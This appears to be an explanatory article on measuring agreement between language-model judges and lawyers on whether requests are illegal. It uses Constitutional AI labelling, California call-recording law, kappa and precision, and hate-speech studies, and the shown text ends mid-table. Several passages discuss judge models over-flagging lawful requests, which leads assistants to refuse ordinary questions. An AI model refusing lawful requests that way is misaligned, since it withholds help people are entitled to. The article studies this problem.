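# Agreement between language-model judges and lawyers on whether requests are illegal

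## How a language model comes to label requests as illegal

Companies that build AI assistants train them on labels, which might record that a request is harmful or that one of two responses is better. People once supplied nearly all of these labels, but developers now get many of them from language models. Labels produced this way are called AI feedback, and a language model that produces them is called a judge model. The judge model receives a written principle, along with a request or two candidate responses to one, and returns a label. Some principles are legality principles, which require the judge model to decide whether something is illegal, a question people normally take to a lawyer. The assistant then learns from the judge model's answers, including the wrong ones. It learns to turn away people with ordinary questions if the judge model labels lawful things illegal, and to help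 with unlawful things if the judge model misses them.

### The Constitutional AI procedure

The best-documented version of the method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, but the only human input on harm was a short list of principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples.

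The first phase produces better responses for the assistant to imitate. The researchers began with a model that had been rewarded only for helpfulness and so would comply with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. After each answer, they told the model to criticise it under one principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite it. In the paper's running example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When told to identify ways in which its response is harmful, dangerous or illegal, among other faults, the model says that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is "possibly illegal". Its revision advises against the idea. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, with a fresh principle each time, and then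 trained a new model on the revisions.

The second phase produces preferences. The newly trained model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge model (Bai and colleagues call it the feedback model) then receives the conversation, one principle from a second list of 16, and the two responses under the letters A and B. It need not write any explanation. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its answer and rescale the two so that they add up to one:

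label for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

For instance, probabilities of 0.42 for A and 0.18 for B give a label of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. This preference label records which response the judge model prefers and how strongly. Graded labels worked much better in training than all-or-nothing ones. In a variant, the judge model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It then assigned nearly all the probability to one response, and the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses.

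The researchers then mixed the 182,831 harmlessness labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a preference model on the mixture to score individual responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. Nobody consults the principles again at this stage, so any misreading of them by the judge model carries over into the scores.

Anthropic's constitutions have changed since the 2022 paper. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* describes a later list for Claude in which one principle, modelled on Apple's terms of service, is to choose the response with the least "objectionable, offensive, unlawful" content. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. The 2022 paper is still the most useful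 source on the legal judgement, because it prints every principle alongside the prompts that contained them.

### Where the legal judgement enters

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a model has to interpret a rule at two points in this procedure, when it writes a critique and when it chooses between responses. Six of the 16 critique principles mention illegality or crime, as do two of the 16 comparison principles. If every principle is equally likely to be used, about 85 percent of prompts are critiqued under at least one legality principle over four rounds, and one comparison in eight, or roughly 23,000, is judged under one. No lawyer takes part in the procedure, and Bai and colleagues checked their models' judgements against 438 comparisons written by researchers and against crowdworkers' ratings of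 harm.

Under one of the two comparison principles, the judge model must pick the less harmful response, "paying close attention to whether each response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity". A lawyer applying this principle would first work out what activity each response concerns, then whether the law forbids it, and then whether the response encourages it. The judge model outputs only a number. Since "illegal" appears alongside "unethical" and "immoral", a label of 0.7 for response A could mean that the judge model treated B as encouraging a crime, or that it treated B as lawful but nasty. The judge model must also choose between the responses even if neither has anything to do with crime. He et al. note that the method has no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the case. Comparing the judge model with a lawyer therefore requires asking it the legal question separately,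 because the preference labels alone do not show its answer.

Two of the six critique principles require the strongest argument that the response was illegal or might encourage crime, so the resulting critiques are one-sided by design. Another has the model check whether the advice may encourage illegal or dangerous activity, then revise the response to remove "legally questionable" advice, which is a much wider category. Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Such overstatement may be acceptable when the goal is a milder response, but it is an error in a label that is supposed to track the law.

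### Four things a legality label can describe

The wifi critique contains a small slip that is easy to read past. The instruction asked whether the *response* was illegal, and the critique answered that *hacking* was possibly illegal. Those are separate questions, and at least four of them can hide behind the word "illegal" in a label:

- whether the request is itself unlawful, as when the words alone amount to soliciting a crime;
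- whether the conduct behind the request is unlawful;
- whether it would be unlawful to answer;
- whether a particular response encourages illegal conduct.

The 2022 principles use all of these without distinguishing between them. Some refer to illegal content in the response, others to encouraging illegal activity, and one to "advice or assistance in potentially criminal activities".

The answers can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a user in California asks an AI assistant how to record phone calls without telling the other person.

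Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632* gives California's basic rule. A person commits an offence by intentionally recording a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it to stay among the parties, unless the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. The penalty is a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both.

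For most calls today, the neighbouring section 632.7 matters more. It covers calls with a mobile or cordless phone on at least one end, whether or not they are confidential (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Everyone on those calls must consent to being recorded, whatever the subject, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) guide to the state's recording law. Under an exception in section 633.5 (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 633.5*), one party may record to obtain evidence reasonably believed to relate to certain crimes by another party, including extortion, kidnapping, bribery, violent felonies and domestic violence.

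Whether it is legal to record a call also depends on the jurisdiction. Under the US federal rule described in the Department of Justice's *1055. Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, one party's consent is enough, and that party can be the private caller making the recording, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). In Germany, by contrast, recording another person's non-public speech without authorisation is punishable by up to three years' imprisonment or a fine under section 201, as translated in the University of Kassel's *Criminal Code*.

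| Facts | Rule | May the caller record without telling the other person? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call, mobile or cordless phone on at least one end, no consent | California, section 632.7 | No |
| Private call between two corded landlines, no consent | California, section 632 | No |
| Call between two corded landlines on which the parties may reasonably expect recording | California, section 632 | Yes, because the call is not confidential |
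| Caller reasonably expects evidence of the other party's extortion or domestic violence | California, section 633.5 | Yes |
| Call under US federal law alone | One-party consent | Yes, unless the purpose is criminal or tortious |
| Non-public conversation in Germany | Criminal Code, section 201 | No, unless authorised |

The conduct the Californian user asks about is probably a crime. The most common situation is an ordinary call with at least one mobile phone involved, and only an unusual purpose would make recording it legal. Asking about recording does not violate sections 632 or 632.7, because they punish the recording itself.

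It is harder to tell whether answering would be unlawful. Section 632.7 extends to anyone who "assists in" the interception and recording. Under the general test for helping with a crime, set out in the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 401. Aiding and Abetting* (2025), the prosecution must prove that the crime took place and that the defendant knew of the perpetrator's intention, meant to help, and did help. General instructions to a stranger would usually not meet the knowledge and intent requirements, because the stranger may be documenting threats or may never record a call. Answering is therefore probably lawful even though the conduct is not, but it is uncertain how a court would apply either text to a company whose software gave the instructions.

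The last question can't be answered without a response to examine. An assistant could explain that California requires everyone's consent and suggest announcing the recording at the start of the call. It could also name an app and add tips for hiding the recording from the other person. Both responses meet the same request, but only the second encourages an offence. A lawyer and a judge model could therefore agree on every point of Californian law and still give this request opposite labels, if one labelled the conduct and the other labelled the act of answering.

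### What a lawyer needs and a request leaves out

To answer the question about conduct, a lawyer needs to know which jurisdiction's law applies, what the facts are, what the person intends, and what the rule currently is. The constructed request names a state but omits where the other party is, what kind of phones are in use, what the call is about, and why the user wants a recording. The table shows that several of these details can reverse the answer. The phrase "without telling the other person" also leaves open whether the other person consented, since a company's recorded greeting may already have announced that calls are recorded. A typical real request would leave out the state too, because most people who ask an assistant for help want instructions and have no reason to set out the legally relevant facts.

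The rule is not always settled either. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a Californian appeal court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* that section 632.7 applied only to outsiders who intercept a call, leaving the parties free to record. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision because the text is "most naturally read" as covering both parties and non-parties. A lawyer who followed the appeal court before the reversal would have labelled the user's conduct on an ordinary mobile call lawful.

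Pending bills add further uncertainty. The version of a California bill before a committee in July 2026 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from liability under the state's wiretapping and recording provisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026). The bill's author agreed to narrow it. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) reports that the act the governor signed on September 30 ended private lawsuits over certain kinds of tracking on websites and apps. The rule for phone calls survived, but the earlier version would have changed the answer for a business that records its customers.

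The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs content moderation on online platforms, defines illegal content as information that breaks Union law or the law of any member state (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*). A judge model applying that definition would have to account for 27 national legal systems as well as Union law.

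Bai and colleagues wrote in a footnote that developers should adapt principles to the location where a model will operate. However, their prompt for the judge model includes only a conversation, a principle and two responses, with no place for a location. Unless the user mentions one, the judge model must assume a jurisdiction or choose without considering it. A lawyer who didn't know the location would ask for it or give a conditional answer, but the judge model can do neither because it must choose between the two responses.

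### Three tests of a legality label

A developer who has fixed the question (say, whether the conduct behind the request is unlawful in California) and has a judge model's labels can test three things. The first is whether the model agrees with the lawyer label, which is a legal expert's answer to the same question. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the two answers match; Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance. The second is whether the model agrees with itself when someone submits the identical question many times. Stability measures this as the share of repeated queries that return the model's most common answer. The third is whether the model agrees with itself when the wording changes but the legal facts do not.

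A judge model can label a request the same way each time it is repeated or reworded and still often disagree with lawyers. A model that labels all secret recording illegal will be consistent, but it will always be wrong about a victim of extortion who secretly records the extortionist. A model that applies the federal one-party consent rule everywhere will be just as consistent, but wrong about secretly recorded ordinary calls in California.

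Judge models that agree well with lawyers can still differ greatly in stability. For example, two judge models might each match the lawyers on 80 percent of items. Model X gives the lawyers' answer on the same 80 out of 100 items in every run and the wrong answer on the other 20. Model Y has an 80 percent chance of giving the lawyers' answer on each item, independently in each run. Both score about 80 percent in a single run, so one run cannot distinguish them. But X has a stability of 100 percent and Y of about 80 percent, and two runs of Y will agree with each other on only 68 percent of items (0.8 × 0.8 for both right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both wrong).

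A judge model's label can stay the same when a request is repeated but change when it is reworded, partly because of how researchers extract the label. In the version of Constitutional AI without written reasoning, they read probabilities directly from the judge model, and the same prompt yields essentially the same probabilities each time. That stability comes from the extraction method and isn't evidence that the model understands the law well. The same model might still change its answer if "without telling the other person" became "secretly". When the judge model reasons in writing first, its reasoning can differ between runs, so repeating the prompt does test whether the label is stable. The principle used to judge the request can also vary. Bai and colleagues drew a new principle for each label, and He and colleagues found that judge models can interpret even a single principle in different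 ways.

A rewording test also needs a repetition test for comparison. Model Y changes its answer on 32 percent of items when it gets the same question again, so if it changes its answer equally often between two phrasings, the phrasing may have had no effect. The new phrasing must also keep the legally relevant facts the same. "How do I secretly record my ex's threats?" resembles the original question but adds a purpose that may bring the call under section 633.5, so a judge model that changed its answer could be changing it for the same reason a lawyer would.

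## Collecting lawyers' labels and measuring agreement

To find out whether a judge model agrees with lawyers, a developer first needs labels from lawyers. The developer has to choose the lawyers, decide what to show them, and plan for cases where they disagree. These choices affect the model's score even if its answers stay the same.

### Who labels, and what they read

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) used seven licensed Korean lawyers to check how models had reasoned through legal problems. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, drew its six experts from a pool of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three volunteers whether hateful tweets were prosecutable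 under the laws of Greece, Italy and the UK. The volunteers were a PhD candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and someone with a master's degree in European law.

Whether the labelers are law students or practitioners can matter. *Ideology or Situation Sense* reports an experiment in which law students split over legal problems along the same lines as the general public, though less sharply, while judges did not. A developer whose legality principle covers hate speech, drugs or immigration therefore has a reason to pay for practitioners, ideally ones who work in the relevant field and jurisdiction.

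The lawyers also need a precise question and the relevant law. Korre and colleagues gave their experts English translations of the three countries' statutes. The experts spent about three hours reading and summarising them, and had to study further legislative material before they felt able to judge responsibly. Labelling 100 tweets under all three laws then took about seven hours, partly because the experts had to work out what hashtags, abbreviations and slang meant. If lawyers do this research and the judge model sees only the request, the two may disagree only because the lawyers had read more.

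Instructions should also state how much background the labellers may assume. One tweet in the study read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought the wording did not necessarily reflect a racial motive. The third considered the timing, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and called the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't treat either reading as a mistake, because nobody had told the experts whether to consider political context.

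Sometimes the law restricts what lawyers can label. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, wanted German public prosecutors to judge which posts were punishable, but prosecutors must open an investigation into every punishable post they come across. The researchers therefore gave them 156 invented, unpublished posts.

Labellers should work separately, because agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence that the law is clear. The Korean lawyers worked in two groups that labelled the same samples and could not communicate with each other. Giving each lawyer the items in a different random order also helps. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that people decided pairs of similar legal scenarios differently depending on which came first, although most participants were laypeople.

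### Allowing for doubt

Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to score, but they force a lawyer to hide any doubt. An earlier dataset that Korre and colleagues describe, based partly on the Canadian Criminal Code, added a third option, "Unclear". For requests to an AI assistant, that option could mean either that the request leaves out a decisive fact, such as whether the caller is using a mobile phone, or that the law itself is unsettled. Lawyers should record which one applies, because a developer can fix a missing fact by adding it to the request.

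The developer then has to decide how to score the unclear items. One option is to count "unclear" as a separate answer, which is only fair if the judge model can choose it too. Another is to leave the unclear items out and report how many there were. A third is to treat them as lawful, since criminal law gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. Zufall and colleagues suggest this for posts whose irony or sarcasm makes their meaning uncertain.

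Graded answers keep more information, but grades based on vote counts don't measure how sure each expert was. Korre and colleagues graded tweets by counting three experts' votes. A tweet was "prosecutable" if all three said yes, "likely prosecutable" if two did, "unlikely prosecutable" if one did and "not prosecutable" if none did. A tweet with two yes votes was therefore "likely prosecutable" even if all three experts were certain of their answers. A developer who wants to compare lawyers with a judge model's graded label, such as 0.7, should ask each lawyer for a probability as well.

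Researchers also differ on whether to settle disagreements. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter checked each disputed case against the guidelines and legal theory, then chose one of the original annotators' labels. Korre and colleagues kept the disagreement because they think conflicting expert opinions can all be correct. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, takes a similar view of its 339 disputed items. It draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished a legal concept's "core" of clear cases from its "penumbra" of borderline ones.

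An arbiter can correct a lawyer who misread the request or overlooked an exception, but shouldn't turn an open legal question into a confident yes or no. The developer should keep every lawyer's original answer, since a settled label doesn't show how much the lawyers disagreed. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* reports that many legal datasets have only one annotator per item or give no figure for agreement.

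### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose lawyers label 1,000 requests and call 40 of them illegal. A judge model reviews the same requests and labels as illegal 38 of those 40, plus 96 that the lawyers consider lawful.

| | Lawyers: illegal | Lawyers: lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: illegal | 38 | 96 | 134 |
| Model: lawful | 2 | 864 | 866 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, the share of matching answers, is (38 + 864) / 1,000, or 90.2 percent.

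Precision is the share of the model's "illegal" labels that the lawyers confirmed. The model flagged 134 requests as illegal and the lawyers confirmed 38 of them, so precision is 28 percent. Recall is the share of the requests the lawyers labeled illegal that the model also flagged, which is 38 out of 40, or 95 percent. The model labeled more than three times as many requests illegal as the lawyers did, a pattern known as over-flagging.

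Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept using "illegal" as often as they do now but picked the requests at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The lawyers label 4 percent of requests illegal and the model labels 13.4 percent illegal. By chance, both would label 0.04 × 0.134 = 0.5 percent of requests illegal and 0.96 × 0.866 = 83.1 percent lawful, so chance agreement is 83.7 percent. Observed agreement is 90.2 percent. Kappa, which measures the gain over chance agreement as a share of the largest possible gain, is therefore (0.902 − 0.837) / (1 − 0.837), or only 0.40.

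Raw agreement looks high because most requests are lawful and both the model and the lawyers usually label them that way. A model that labelled every request lawful would reach 96 percent agreement, higher than the model in the example, but it would find no illegal requests and its kappa would be zero.

Human labellers can also agree often but have a low kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators looking for scams in tweets agreed more than 97 percent of the time, but their average kappa (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two labellers) was only 0.25 across languages and 0.33 across samples from English-speaking countries. Scams were rare, and annotators found them harder to label consistently than adult content.

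Kappa and precision depend on how common illegal requests are, so they can change even when the model doesn't. The model in the example catches 95 percent of illegal requests and wrongly flags 10 percent of lawful ones. The next table shows how it would score on other mixes of requests if those two rates stayed the same.

| Illegal requests per 1,000 | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Precision | Recall |
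|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 86% | 95% |
| 40 | 90.2% | 0.40 | 28% | 95% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 0.13 | 8% | 95% |

The last row is realistic. Zufall and colleagues sampled 425 German tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, and only 0.9 percent were punishable under the EU standard. Of the invented posts, whose writers were trying to produce incitement to hatred, 13.5 percent were punishable. A judge model can therefore look precise on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, like those in the Constitutional AI experiments, and still be wrong about most of the ordinary requests it flags. Reports of precision or kappa should include the share of illegal items.

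Because illegal items are rare, testing also takes a lot of lawyers' time. At the pace of Korre and colleagues' experts, each lawyer would need about 70 hours to label 1,000 items, and only 40 of those might be illegal. If a language-model judge flagged 38 of the 40, that result would still be consistent with a true recall anywhere between about 83 and 99 percent.

It costs less to have lawyers read only the requests the model flags and a random sample of the rest. This measures precision well, because the lawyers see all 134 flagged requests, but it measures recall badly, because a sample of 200 from the 866 unflagged requests would more likely than not include neither of the two illegal requests the model missed. To measure recall, a developer needs to add requests that are likely to be illegal, chosen without using the judge model, and then weight the results to match the real mix of requests.

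### How far experts agree with each other

Korre and colleagues' three experts often disagreed with one another about the same 100 tweets.

| Law | Cohen's kappa between pairs | Average | All three say prosecutable | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.31 to 0.59 | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 0.30 to 0.61 | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

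Fifty-two of the tweets were prosecutable under Greek law according to at least one of the three experts, but all three agreed on only four of them. The experts found it hard to decide whether a short tweet without context could incite violence. They also differed on how to distinguish hate speech from defamation.

The vote counts imply that two experts gave the same answer on an average of 68 percent of tweets under Greek law and 78 percent under each of the others. The French study shows why studies should report kappa alongside such figures. Two annotators trained in French civil law decided whether a court had applied a given article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6 percent of items, slightly less than the Greek figure, but their kappa, 0.33, was higher. They must have divided their answers almost evenly between yes and no, so chance would have produced agreement about half the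 time, compared with roughly 60 percent for the Greek labels.

The researchers then tested two models from 2024, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B, on the same tweets. They measured each model's average distance from the experts' ratings on the four-point scale, where the largest possible error is three points. Without examples or the text of the law, Qwen2 was off by about 1.3 points and Llama 3 by 1.6 to 1.8. Both did worse than answering "not prosecutable" every time, which would have given an error of 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK. Adding the statute usually helped. With the Italian law and 12 labelled examples, Qwen2's error fell to 0.57, but the same set-up still did worse than the constant answer on the Greek and UK labels.

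The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or national origin. Zufall and colleagues split this offence into a decision tree, which two laypeople used to judge whether each post targeted a protected group and whether it incited hatred or violence. A fully qualified lawyer labelled 101 of the posts in the same way. Kappas between the three annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for their judgments of the target group and the conduct, but only from 0.33 to 0.43 for whether the post was punishable.

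These figures measure agreement among two laypeople and one lawyer, not agreement between lawyers. The researchers conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on their interpretation. However, part of the drop in agreement occurs simply because a post counts as punishable only if both parts are present, so a disagreement about either can change the final label. Punishable posts were also rare, at 40 out of 1,006 after a legal expert had settled the differences, which lowers kappa. Agreement on "inciting hatred" ranged from 0.00 to 0.39, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 on "inciting violence", a difference the broad categories hide.

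The prosecutors agreed with each other much more. They judged the invented posts under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, using only their training and experience, and Zufall and colleagues report a high kappa between them. Laypeople given the text of the same section agreed very little. The prosecutors specialised in online crime and were applying their own country's law, whereas Korre and colleagues' experts were interpreting three countries' laws in translation. Invented posts may also be clearer than real ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that specialists can agree well when they apply a law they know.

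Agreement on other legal tasks falls in between. The experts for *AIReg-Bench* attended a training session, and three of them reviewed each item. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.651. *AIReg-Bench* describes this as moderate agreement, but too low for strong conclusions.

### Judges given the same facts

An experiment on judges suggests that more experience might not remove the disagreement. In *Fractured Justice*, Cox (2020) presented nine simulated disputes about evidence-gathering and case management to 61 volunteer judges in 166 conferences. Judges who heard the same facts usually reached different outcomes. Their gender, experience and ideology didn't explain the differences, and very few consistently favoured one type of party. Judges agreed more under the vaguest standards than under rules that listed several factors or presumed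 a particular outcome. A developer should therefore test a more detailed legality principle before assuming it will increase agreement among lawyers.

Differences in strictness also don't fully explain why judges disagree. BI Norwegian Business School's *A judge's gavel* (2026) describes a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the US, in which several judges decide the same case. In up to half of the cases on which judges disagreed, they didn't follow their usual order of strictness, so a usually lenient judge might want the harsher result. If lawyers behave the same way, subtracting each lawyer's average severity from their labels won't make the labels match.

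In another experiment, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real international tribunal case. The researchers varied whether the briefs contained a weak precedent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant, but *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* reports that the precedent had no detectable effect. Giving labellers a relevant authority therefore doesn't guarantee that it will influence their answers.

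The widest differences are over punishment. In *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments*, Horan describes a 1974 study in which 50 judges sentenced the same hypothetical offenders. Their sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years.

Judges have wide discretion in sentencing and case management, and two judges can choose different sentences while agreeing that the defendant broke the law. These studies therefore probably overstate how much lawyers would disagree about whether an act is illegal. But they do show that experienced professionals can reach different results from identical facts, so a developer should measure how much the lawyers disagree instead of assuming that they agree.

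### How disagreement limits a model's score

If lawyers disagree with one another, even a flawless judge model will appear to make mistakes. A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Assume that each tweet has one right answer under Greek law and that each expert finds it independently with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The experts agreed on 68 percent of tweets, which gives p = 0.8. A model that was always right would therefore match a single expert on only 80 percent of tweets, and the majority vote of three such experts on about 90 percent.

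Real experts are unlikely to err independently. If they share misunderstandings, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and the figure of 0.8 is too high. Where the law is unsettled, there is no single right answer for the model to find.

Small errors in the reference labels distort results more when illegal requests are rare. If 40 of the 1,000 requests are illegal, a lawyer who recognises all of them but mislabels 2 percent of the 960 lawful ones will label about 59 requests illegal. A perfect model would flag only the 40, so its recall measured against the lawyer's labels would be 68 percent, even though it missed no illegal requests.

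For this reason, a score such as 80 percent agreement means little unless we know how a human would have scored on the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about comparisons with a majority vote, noting that individual annotators also depart from the majority, so the best achievable score depends on the task. It is fairer to compare the model's score with another lawyer's score on the same items.

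### Testing whether a model can stand in for one more expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned that comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three human labellers and usually between 50 and 100 items. With three lawyers, A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Set A aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining lawyers (B and C) whose answer the model matches, and the share whose answer A matches.
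2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than A's figure minus an allowance, written ε.
4. Repeat with B and then C set aside, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the lawyers.

With yes-or-no labels, the model and A tie on most items. One scores higher than the other on an item only if they give different labels and B and C agree with each other.

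The allowance is there because a model's labels are much cheaper than a person's. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Lawyers count as experts, so a model can pass even if it matches the other lawyers noticeably less well than the lawyer it would replace does.

That makes the basic test unsafe when illegality is rare. If three lawyers unanimously call four of 100 requests illegal and the other 96 lawful, a model that always answers "lawful" does at least as well as any of the lawyers on 96 percent of the requests, and each lawyer does at least as well as the model on 100 percent. The gap of 0.04 is well inside the allowance, so the model passes even though it cannot detect illegality. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and found a similar problem in a dataset where 89 percent of the human scores were identical.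 They correct for it by weighting the items so that each possible answer has the same total weight. The four illegal requests then carry half of the total weight, the gap grows to 0.5 and the model fails.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) have already used the test on legal work in *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. They needed an automatic way to grade long answers. Three experts, each with a Swiss master's degree in law and a doctorate finished or under way, independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points on average. A version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones was 0.49.

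The model grader used the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Fan and colleagues set ε to zero, which gave the grader no allowance. It won all three comparisons, scoring closer than the excluded expert to the other two experts' average score on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

This is good evidence that models can grade law exams, but grading an exam answer differs from deciding whether something is illegal. The graders had reference answers written by professors, and two legally trained researchers had refined the models' instructions in a pilot study. A model judging a request about recording a phone call has no reference answer. Fan and colleagues also found that models and humans differed most on answers where the experts themselves disagreed, and legality labels most need checking in borderline cases.

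A model can also pass the test and still be wrong about the law. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test returns the majority vote for categories and the average for numerical scores. A model that matched the majority of lawyers on every request, including those the majority got wrong, would therefore get the best possible result.

Large projects often can't have the same three lawyers label every item. The *AltRA-Test*, which Omar and colleagues introduced in November 2026, doesn't require this. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panels falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. In experiments with 18 models on 20 datasets, 35 percent of model-dataset pairs passed under the standard prompt and 47 percent under the best prompt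 for each model. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. Korre and colleagues' Greek labels have an average kappa of 0.19, just below that threshold. Before testing a model on that question, a developer would need to find out why the experts disagree, perhaps by clarifying how much context they may use or by recruiting Greek criminal lawyers.

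A developer who can afford only one lawyer can use another variant from Calderon and colleagues, which treats the lawyer's answers as correct and checks whether the model matches them better than human non-experts do. In Zufall and colleagues' study, the two laypeople matched the lawyer on punishability with kappas of 0.43 and 0.37 after training on the decision tree, which gives a rough idea of the agreement a model would have to beat.

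## Comparing models with lawyers on punishable speech

Researchers have compared models with legal experts most closely on speech offences, such as incitement to hatred and criminal insult. These offences are convenient to test because the words themselves are the act, so a lawyer can find most of the facts needed to judge a tweet in its text. Deciding whether someone may record a phone call, by contrast, requires facts that a request usually leaves out. Whether a post is punishable is also a yes-or-no question, which legal experts have already answered for some collections of posts. The results are most relevant to a developer who wants to know whether the words of a request are themselves unlawful.

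### What counts as incitement to hatred in Germany

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. A post breaks this law only if it meets three conditions.

| Condition | What the section requires | Offensive post that would probably fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person attacked for belonging to one | Crude abuse of a finance minister over taxes |
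| Conduct | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or violating human dignity through insults, malicious maligning or defamation | A statement that the writer despises a religious group and avoids its members |
| Public peace | A manner suited to disturbing the public peace | A hateful remark to one friend in private |

The conduct condition is the hardest to apply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that incitement must be suited to heightening hostility beyond "mere rejection and contempt", so a post can be openly contemptuous and still lawful. Insulting a group counts only if the insult also violates human dignity. However, the abuse of the finance minister might be a criminal insult under section 185. A judge model asked whether a post is "illegal", with no section named, would need to consider both offences.

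### Giving models the constitution, the statute or the case law

In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested whether models apply section 130(1) as experts do, and whether giving them more legal information helps. They used 150 of the invented German posts from Zufall and colleagues' study. Three experts and two groups of laypeople had already labelled these posts. The models, all released in 2024, were Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2. The researchers wrote six paraphrases of every prompt and averaged the results.

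The researchers gave the model law at three levels. At the constitutional level, they asked whether free speech under Article 5(1) of the Basic Law covered the post. At the statutory level, they asked whether the post was criminally relevant under section 130(1), giving the section's number, its text or a simplified text. In other versions, they told the model to consider the target and conduct before answering, or asked about each in a separate prompt. The separate prompts left out the public-peace condition. At the case-law level, they added courts' definitions of the terms, decided examples (three positive and three negative for each step), or both.

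The table gives the average Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts. The last column averages the four models.

| Law supplied | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), number only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Article 5(1), text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Section 130(1), number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
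| Section 130(1), text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Section 130(1), simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Text, with target and conduct to consider first | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Separate prompts for target and conduct | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Separate prompts with definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
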